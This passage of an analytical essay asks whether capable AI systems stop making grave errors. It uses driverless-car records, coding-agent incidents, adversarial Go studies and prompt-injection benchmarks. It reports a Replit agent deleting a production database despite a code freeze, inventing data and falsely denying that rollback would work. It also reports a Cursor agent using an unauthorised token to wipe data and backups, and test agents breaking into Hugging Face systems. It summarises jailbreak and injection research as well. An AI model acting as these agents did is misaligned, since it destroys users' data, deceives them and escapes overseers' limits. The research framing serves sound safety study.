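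But the insurer would need to know that the risk had fallen. By the rule of three, supporting even the original figure of 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 disaster-free years of operation, and confirming six halvings would take about 1.9 million. A regulator who sets a maximum failure rate has the same problem. The airliner target that Littlewood and Strigini quote excludes software faults. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that probabilistic testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

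Institutions can work around this by judging how a firm designs and monitors its systems. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share liability, along with rules that regulators revise on a schedule as evidence arrives. The reply is right that outside pressure can correct a firm's incentives, but it works much better when someone can estimate the risk.

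### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

Recording only whether each output was acceptable discards a lot of information. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still comply in one of every thousand attempts at the same request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured this probability for each query in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and used it to predict what would happen with far more queries.

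A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. With more queries, the highest elicitation probability tends to rise, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually effective query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that if *Q* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then −ln *Q* should shrink as a power of *n*.

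Suppose that −ln *Q* is 16 for the worst query in a hundred and 8 for the worst in a thousand. These are probabilities of about one in nine million and one in 3,000, so a test with one output per query would almost certainly find nothing. But if −ln *Q* keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4 at 10,000 queries, where the worst query would succeed about 2% of the time, and 2 at 100,000, where it would succeed about 14% of the time.

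Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in each test set. In their main experiments, machine-written queries asked for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method therefore covered much rarer queries than the rule of three, which could at best have shown from 900 queries that fewer than one in 300 was dangerous.

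Across all settings, including smaller test sets, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and they made up 34% of forecasts. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the most dangerous ones, underestimated 72% of the time.

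The researchers also predicted how often a model would pick multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, given different instructions about its role. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's answers may not match what it does in a real task.

The researchers tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast required generating the larger set of queries. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody can confirm this in the same way. The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses for models. Most importantly, someone has to specify the behaviour in advance, which is possible for a known poison but not for a danger that nobody has recognised, such as mirror life before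 scientists warned about it.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, studied even rarer events in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate the chance that small language models would produce a particular word or word fragment when given random text of a specified kind. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have found nothing. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text.

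One approach, importance sampling, tests a model more often on the inputs where it is most likely to fail, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose that a model fails only on inputs containing a certain word, which occurs in one input in a million, and that it fails on a tenth of those. A tester can put the word into half the test inputs, see failures 5% of the time, and multiply by two in a million to correct for how rare the word normally is. This gives the correct rate of one in ten million after perhaps a few hundred runs. But the tester has to find the word first, and the estimate may be zero if they miss it.

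The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of failure. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and split each record into two parts, one along a direction that led towards the target output and the other containing everything else. They combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target. The count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies the same range of probabilities, points out that the procedure guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated. They can still depend on each other in more complicated ways, which biases the estimate.

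Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually more accurate. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it might work where no search can find a bad input. Developers could also train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a failure they have never seen. These methods are still a long way from a safety test, because the largest model had four layers, the researchers drew each piece of the input text independently, and the output they looked for was a single word, which is much easier to define than a catastrophe.

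### Which methods would the market supply?

Ordinary product development already involves large test sets, staged releases and failure reporting. It would probably also lead companies to make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, because a company that answers billions of queries will soon encounter one-in-a-million failures and have to explain them to customers. The forecasts can also help companies decide how to spend their testing budgets. Importance sampling has some commercial value too, because it can find inputs that trigger failures, which engineers can then try to fix.

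Firms have much less incentive to invest in methods that estimate one-in-a-billion risks without any example of failure. A firm that wouldn't pay to halve the risk of disaster has little reason to pay for a better estimate of it, unless an insurer or regulator asks for one. So far, most of the interest in these methods has come from researchers who care about safety for its own sake.

Commercial pressure may also make systems harder to validate. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that engineers who moved a function from hardware to software often used the new flexibility to make the product more complex. They found this understandable in routine, low-risk uses but questionable where lives were at stake. Companies that sell general-purpose AI agents have a similar reason to keep adding abilities, and each new ability adds situations that tests would have to cover.

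## What do serious errors by capable systems show?

Unlike test scores, accidents show things such as what a system misunderstood, who was harmed and whether the developer's fix worked. This makes them a good test of the premise that visible mistakes get corrected. Coding agents and driverless taxis are useful cases because both can do real damage and outsiders have examined some of their accidents.

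### Two deleted databases

Replit's coding agent writes and edits software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the production database, which held real records. According to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, the agent also made up data to cover the error.

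The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of the live and development databases. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the separation would "categorically" prevent such deletions.

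None of these repairs required a more capable model. An agent without access to live data can't delete it, however badly it reasons. The repairs are still ordinary product development, so they are evidence that companies fix embarrassing mistakes, but not that the mistakes disappear because models become more capable.

Nine months later, a similar accident happened with a different coding tool and a much stronger model. PocketOS is a startup that makes software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, the model for which METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when it found that a credential didn't match. Without asking, it looked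 for a way round the problem and found an API token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file.

The agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it with a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), but this weaker source gets the date of the accident wrong.

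Tom's Hardware reported that Crane blamed "systemic failures" at his suppliers as well as the agent. He has a point, because a careless human with the same token could also have destroyed the data and its backups with one command. But the agent's skill also contributed to the accident, because a weaker agent might have given up when the first credential failed instead of finding another.

It is hard to tell whether either deletion was a competence failure. When their users questioned them, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and Crane's listed the safety rules it had broken. These explanations are weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its mistake that doesn't match what happened inside it.

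If Crane's agent falsely believed that its command would affect only the staging environment, it lacked knowledge or care. Using a key that nobody had given it for the task looks more like disregard for limits. The Replit case is even harder to attribute to a lack of skill, because Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. Shah and colleagues define knowledge broadly, and by their definition an agent given that instruction arguably knew that the deletion was unwanted. That would make the deletion misalignment rather than a mistake. A more competent agent might still invent data to hide a failure, and the invented data could be more convincing.

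### Cruise

The Cruise collision is a clearer competence failure. Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and in August 2023 regulators allowed it to charge for rides across the city at any hour. On the night of October 2, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but also hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

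Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had lost track of the pedestrian and classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible after a scrape with another car but dangerous when someone is trapped underneath. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

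Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a collision like this one. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven roughly five million driverless miles by then. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so the company could easily have driven those miles without discovering the fault.

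The repair was never properly tested in service. Cruise had shown regulators a video of the crash without telling them that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the collision, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

Other developers could see from Cruise's collapse that one badly handled crash might ruin them, which gives them a strong commercial reason to avoid a similar one. But the same fear gives them a reason to say as little as possible about their mistakes, and other people can't help correct errors they don't know about. The collapse also makes the industry's safety record harder to interpret, because if companies with bad accidents leave the market, the survivors will look safer on average even if none of them has improved.

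### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo is the best case for leaving competence to the industry. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, compared with its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the distance Waymo has driven, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of 404. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include any in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

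Waymo chose these comparisons itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its method has passed peer review in papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found a large benefit, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Waymo had 76% fewer such crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

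Critics object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae reports that they think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo's strongest answer is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer equipment seems to explain little of the gap. Emergency braking also mostly prevents rear-end crashes, while Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections. How Waymo compares with alert, sober drivers is still unknown, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

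Waymo's advantage over human drivers is clearer than its recent improvement. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in March 2026, at about 170 million miles. It reported the same figure in June, at 220 million miles, and again at 271 million. Cumulative figures can hide recent changes, but the roughly 100 million miles added since March limit how large a hidden change could be. If the human benchmark stayed about the same, the reduction over those miles was also between roughly 81% and 83%.

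The reduction in serious injury crashes did grow, from 92% to 95%. However, the latest figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, so one or two more would change it noticeably. Waymo also needs police reports to classify these crashes, and it marks a crash as "unknown" until the report arrives. A constant advantage might still be progress, since Waymo was entering new cities and expanding its service. But the injury figures don't show the steady fall in errors that we would expect if the argument were right.

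Waymo got its results by doing more than making a more capable driver. It chooses where its cars operate, lets them contact a human for help in confusing situations, and assesses each new software release against internal safety criteria. Federal rules require it to report crashes. Its record is good evidence that a commercial company can make a capable system much safer than people when it works hard on safety and regulators are watching. It is weaker evidence about a developer who does only what is needed to raise average performance.

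### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls are mostly software updates, so they can show whether a known error goes away. In late 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other (Waymo, 2024). A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software misjudged which way the pickup would move, as The Drive explained. Waymo updated the software in its cars and filed a recall.

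Other errors have been harder to fix. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. Austin's school district recorded 19 occasions in the 2025–26 school year when a Waymo illegally passed one of its buses, according to The Robot Report. In one case, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

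According to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, Waymo finished installing a software fix across its fleet in November 2025 and told regulators the next month that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles. More incidents followed in January. In November 2026, NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was installed.

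A problem on freeways also returned. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Waymo resumed freeway service that summer, but its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9, according to AutoSpies' account of the recall filings, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California banned the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo stopped freeway service across the country and filed another recall. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

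A second recall filed the same day concerned a crash in May. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. It could evidently recognise the officer's signal but did not treat it as still in force once the officer was out of sight. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6. That is too recent to know whether the repair will last.

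These are all competence failures, and Waymo had strong reasons to fix them. They were also visible, at least after schools, police and regulators complained. If the argument is right, such mistakes will be corrected, and perhaps they eventually will be, but the first fixes for the errors involving school buses and freeway closures did not end the problem. The freeway service stopped in November only because of a state ban.

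Most of these errors hardly affect Waymo's crash rates. Its published comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, and passing a school bus changes the figures only if the car hits someone. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate safety figures can make unusual cases like these seem less important. Waymo can therefore have a low injury rate and still make recurring errors.

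### What incidents can prove

An incident counts against the argument only if a lack of competence caused it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive was apparently to understand how the test was scored. If so, greater skill would not have prevented the intrusion, and might have made it more effective. OpenAI's failure to contain the agents was a human mistake, but the agents' own conduct was a problem of motives rather than competence.

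If a lack of competence caused the error, one incident is enough to refute the claim that capable systems no longer make grave errors. Rabanser and colleagues introduce their study of reliability with the Replit case and two others. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The developers of these systems had themselves assessed them as capable before they failed in use.

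Incidents alone can't refute the weaker claim that such errors are becoming rarer. Suppose, with invented figures, that coding agents delete two live databases in a year when people give them a million jobs, and six the next year, when people give them ten million. The number of deletions would triple, but the chance of one per job would fall by 70%. Conversely, if companies stopped giving agents access to live data, deletions could become less common even though the agents were just as error-prone.

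The number of reported incidents is also a poor guide to the number that occur, because most accidents may go unreported. Crane's post about PocketOS attracted 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI, but a company that restores a backup may tell nobody. Incident registers can also exaggerate the harm. The OECD entry on Replit, parts of which an AI wrote, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin had recovered the data.

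A count of driverless-car crashes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the crashes were and how many miles the cars drove. Federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months, but they count any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. In 41% of the reported crashes between vehicles or involving a single vehicle, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Researchers at IIHS also identified 50 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police that involved cars from Cruise, the company behind the industry's most public failure. They could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because it had not published its mileage. Only Waymo supplied the driverless mileage they needed.

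Some of Waymo's errors should be measured against the number of times its cars could have made them, rather than the miles they drove. Most of the school bus incidents happened after the update, but Waymo was also driving much more by then. It covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, nearly a fifth of its lifetime total. The update may have reduced the chance of passing a stopped bus without eliminating it. To find out, regulators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the update, and how often they failed to stop.

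Coding agents need a similar record. It should show how many jobs gave an agent the power to destroy live data, in what share of those jobs the agent did so without permission, and how often users recovered the data. The companies that run these agents could probably extract much of this from their logs. Without these figures, the deletions at Replit and PocketOS show that a capable agent can make this error, but not whether a user was safer in 2026 than in 2025.

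### Many copies of the same mistake

Shah and colleagues' comparison with human error is weakest where many copies of one system share a flaw. People's mistakes rarely grow into large disasters, partly because colleagues who haven't made the same mistake often notice in time, and identical copies can't check each other in this way.

If 1,000 power stations are each run by a person with a one-in-1,000 chance of making a serious error on any day, and the errors are independent, there will be about one error a day on average. The chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million. If the stations are instead run by copies of an AI system that all fail under the same condition, and that condition occurs on one day in 1,000, the average is still one error a day, but all 1,000 fail together roughly once every three years. A society that can cope with one failed power station every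 day may not be able to cope with 1,000 failures at once.

The towed truck in Phoenix was a small example. A human driver who saw the first collision might have kept well away from the truck. The second Waymo had the same software as the first and misread the same unusual object. Nobody had time to change the software in the few minutes between the collisions.

An ordinary programming error caused a far larger failure on July 19, 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's software supplied 20 values for the file's rules to check, but one rule referred to a 21st. Computers crashed when they tried to read the missing value. Earlier files had not used the 21st value, so neither CrowdStrike's tests nor months of normal operation had exposed the fault. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines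 cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which would be a fast response to most human errors but was too slow for software that updates automatically. AI agents can also act faster than their supervisors. Crane could not have intervened during the nine seconds the agent took to delete his database, even if he had been watching. Requiring approval before the command, or keeping backups out of the agent's reach, would have worked because neither depends on a human reacting in time.

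Identical copies also have an advantage, because developers can repair them all at once. When one taxi driver learns to handle a badly towed truck, other drivers don't learn it too, but Waymo can update every car. This may make a fleet safer than human drivers over the long run, if the first failure is small enough to survive and the repair works. Even then, a repair can't always undo the damage. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's file had crashed would not restart until someone fixed them by hand.

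The comparison with human error is therefore still useful, but only if people adapt their safety practices to systems that share faults. After its outage, which fell well short of what Shah and colleagues call severe harm, CrowdStrike adopted one of the remedies they recommend. It began releasing such files in stages, so that a fault would reach only a few machines at first. Staged release should work well against a file that crashes a computer immediately, but it would do little about the power grid AI that misjudges how its equipment behaves at minus 40 degrees. If the rollout took place in summer, that system could pass every stage and be running the whole grid before the first severe cold.

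## Does resistance to adversaries improve with capability?

A severe winter will eventually expose the power grid AI's mistake by chance, but people can search for mistakes. Suppose an AI agent that pays invoices has a fault that only one ordinary invoice in a billion would trigger. If the agent handles a million invoices a day, the fault would cause a wrong payment about once every three years, but a fraudster who finds out what triggers it can cause one every day.

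Ordinary tests estimate a system's average loss over the situations it normally encounters, while an adversary looks for the situation with the largest loss. Fixing common errors lowers the average, but the worst case doesn't improve if the adversary can still find even one equally bad situation. Researchers therefore often measure adversarial robustness by how many attempts, or how much computing power, an attack needs.

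An attack that rarely works may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts, and may then be able to reuse the attack that worked.

### Superhuman Go programs

The clearest example of great skill alongside a glaring weakness comes from the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

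Researchers trained a program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's neural network but not see its parameters, and it could make only legal moves. The first version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked that strategy with a simple rule and trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

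The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones. KataGo didn't detect the threat to the ring until it was too late.

People could use the adversary's strategy too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players used the same strategy to beat several other Go programs.

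KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before a deliberate search found them. KataGo's games against itself hadn't exposed them either, though each copy was playing to win.

### Repairs that did not last

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with the dangerous ring. Later versions learned to beat the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

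For another defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the remaining defence, they built a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. The table gives the results, including one from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research.

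| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
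| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version did worse than its predecessor at 65,536 visits, but it also faced a different adversary, so the table doesn't show that KataGo had become weaker. The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary nearly always lost once the defended program could search more deeply. But every defence failed against some new adversary. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the same ring, and amateurs can easily learn to guard against all of these variations.

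Defending against a fixed attack took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, though they also suggest training it against a more varied population of opponents.

These experiments are now a few years old. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines a transformer with the older design. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. The newest KataGo network in their own tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether the 2026 version has the same weakness.

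Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because an opponent has few legal moves and every training game already has a loser. But a Go program is at a disadvantage to a language model in one way, because nobody can simply tell it to watch out for rings of stones.

### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether size alone makes language models harder to fool. The researchers used two families of models, and the largest model had over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In most tasks, a model sorted text into two categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Automated attacks added text to inputs that the model had classified correctly, and the researchers counted how often its answer became wrong.

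Without defensive training, whether larger models resisted attacks better depended on the task. For film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. For spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference.

The researchers then used adversarial training, in which a model is trained on examples that have fooled it. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computing power. They were also better at resisting slightly altered attacks, though no model reliably resisted attacks that had changed more.

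Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender used more for adversarial training. The attacker's compute grew roughly as the defender's compute raised to a power *s*, and *s* was less than 1 for every model size. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. But larger models were harder to attack when the defender used the same amount of compute. If that trend continues, defence could eventually require less compute than attack.

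This comparison is about how fast each side's effort grows, not which side's effort is larger. A defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to attack each input separately. In practice an attacker may find one method that works many times, as the human Go players did. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and most only classified text.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) adds a reason for caution about judging resistance by the computing power an attack requires. It compared models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that attacking the larger ones took more computing power, but they were not necessarily harder to fool to the same degree. Part of the increase comes from running a larger model. If each query to the largest model takes 14 times as much computing power as a query to the smallest, an attacker who needs the same number of queries will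 use 14 times as much, even though the model is no better at resisting.

### More time to reason

Developers also make models more capable by letting them reason for longer before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from adversarial attacks. They did not train the models against these attacks.

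In one set of tests, an adversary tried to make a model give a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. In another, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. In both, the attacks usually succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell to nearly zero. This fits the view that ordinary progress makes models more robust, since developers lengthen reasoning mainly to get better answers.

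The benefit was smaller against human attackers. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break rules about harmful content, without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts needed would deter a casual attacker but do little to stop a determined one.

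Reasoning also gave little protection when it was unclear what the rules forbade, because a model can't work out the right decision from rules that don't settle the case. Zaremba and colleagues had a program reword harmful requests, and it kept finding versions that the model would answer, however long the model reasoned.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust too when attackers couldn't see the reasoning, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, for example because of adversarial training. Longer reasoning may therefore add to dedicated defences more than it replaces them.

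### The 2026 measurements

Newer tests have looked at indirect prompt injection, in which an agent encounters hostile instructions while doing a legitimate task. For example, someone might hide a command in an email, and the user's agent might obey it while sorting the inbox.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

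More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but the correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test was only −0.31 and was not statistically significant. With 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability could still have a strong benefit. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. But attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, even though the two had similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for robustness than its capability. They turned off extended reasoning for most of the models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the competition provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps models resist attacks.

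*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models on 40 longer tasks, such as fixing software and managing files. Without added defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The attack success rate was again weakly correlated with scores on a test of general knowledge (−0.28). If the relationship is linear, capability would explain less than a tenth of the variation between models in either study.

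Newer and larger models did not consistently resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the low rate as evidence of robustness. Neither study included the strongest models available by late 2026.

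On a harder set of attacks, simply warning models not to follow instructions hidden in outside content cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. A Go program can't be given such a warning. But these attacks were written in advance, and Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily beat systems with a previously reported attack success rate of zero.

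The software around the model also affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their own test software and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% worked again. Some of this drop may be chance, because an attack that works once can fail the next time, even against the same model in the same setting.

### Can the argument leave adversaries out?

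Someone who expects ordinary progress to make AI systems competent could accept all of this. Shah and colleagues are optimistic about mistakes because they involve no adversary, and they treat misuse as a separate problem with its own safeguards. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, we learn little about whether the chatbot would make dangerous mistakes for an honest user. The Go results might also seem irrelevant to a company whose customers aren't trying to defeat its product.

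This reply works when the user is the adversary, but less well when an honest user sends an agent into places where other people can leave instructions for it. If a human assistant paid a forged invoice, the employer would call it a mistake, even though a criminal had planned the fraud. Similarly, an agent that obeys a command hidden in an email may be trying to help its user but failing to distinguish information from instructions. That is a competence failure, and reading email is an ordinary part of an assistant's job.

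The test figures overstate how often this would happen in normal use, because the competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they wanted it to take, and because most emails are harmless. To use invented figures, if an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day, one in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of hostile documents succeed, the agent would be compromised about once in 1,000 days. A company with 10,000 such agents would have about ten compromises a day, and an attacker who found a reliable method could use it against all of them at once.

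AI companies have commercial reasons to prevent this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped design the competition's scenarios, and differences between model families suggest that some companies' training has worked better than others'. This supports a broad version of the argument, in which ordinary progress includes whatever security work customers will pay for.

But customers can complain only about failures they notice. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and was compromised in 26.3%, so in at least 20.6% of them it must have done the user's task while also following the attacker's instructions. A developer who relied on user complaints might never learn about these failures.

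### Training against a judge

An AI system can also face a search for its weaknesses even when nobody wants to attack it. Developers often train a language model to give answers that a second model scores highly. If the second model overrates some bad answers, this training will tend to find them.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a bad answer to which the judge gives its highest score. A developer who generates one answer has a 0.01% chance of getting such an answer. A developer who generates 10,000 independent answers has a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of getting at least one. If good answers never score as high, keeping the top-scoring answer then means keeping a bad one. Training repeats a similar selection many times and makes the favoured answers more common, so the bad answers that the judge overrates can go from rare to common.

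In OpenAI's experiment on ambiguous rules, a program kept rewording harmful requests until a grading model marked o1's response as harmful. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, but Zaremba and colleagues think many of the reworded requests had become harmless, so o1 was right to answer them. If so, in those cases the program had found errors in the grader rather than in o1. This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, and the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

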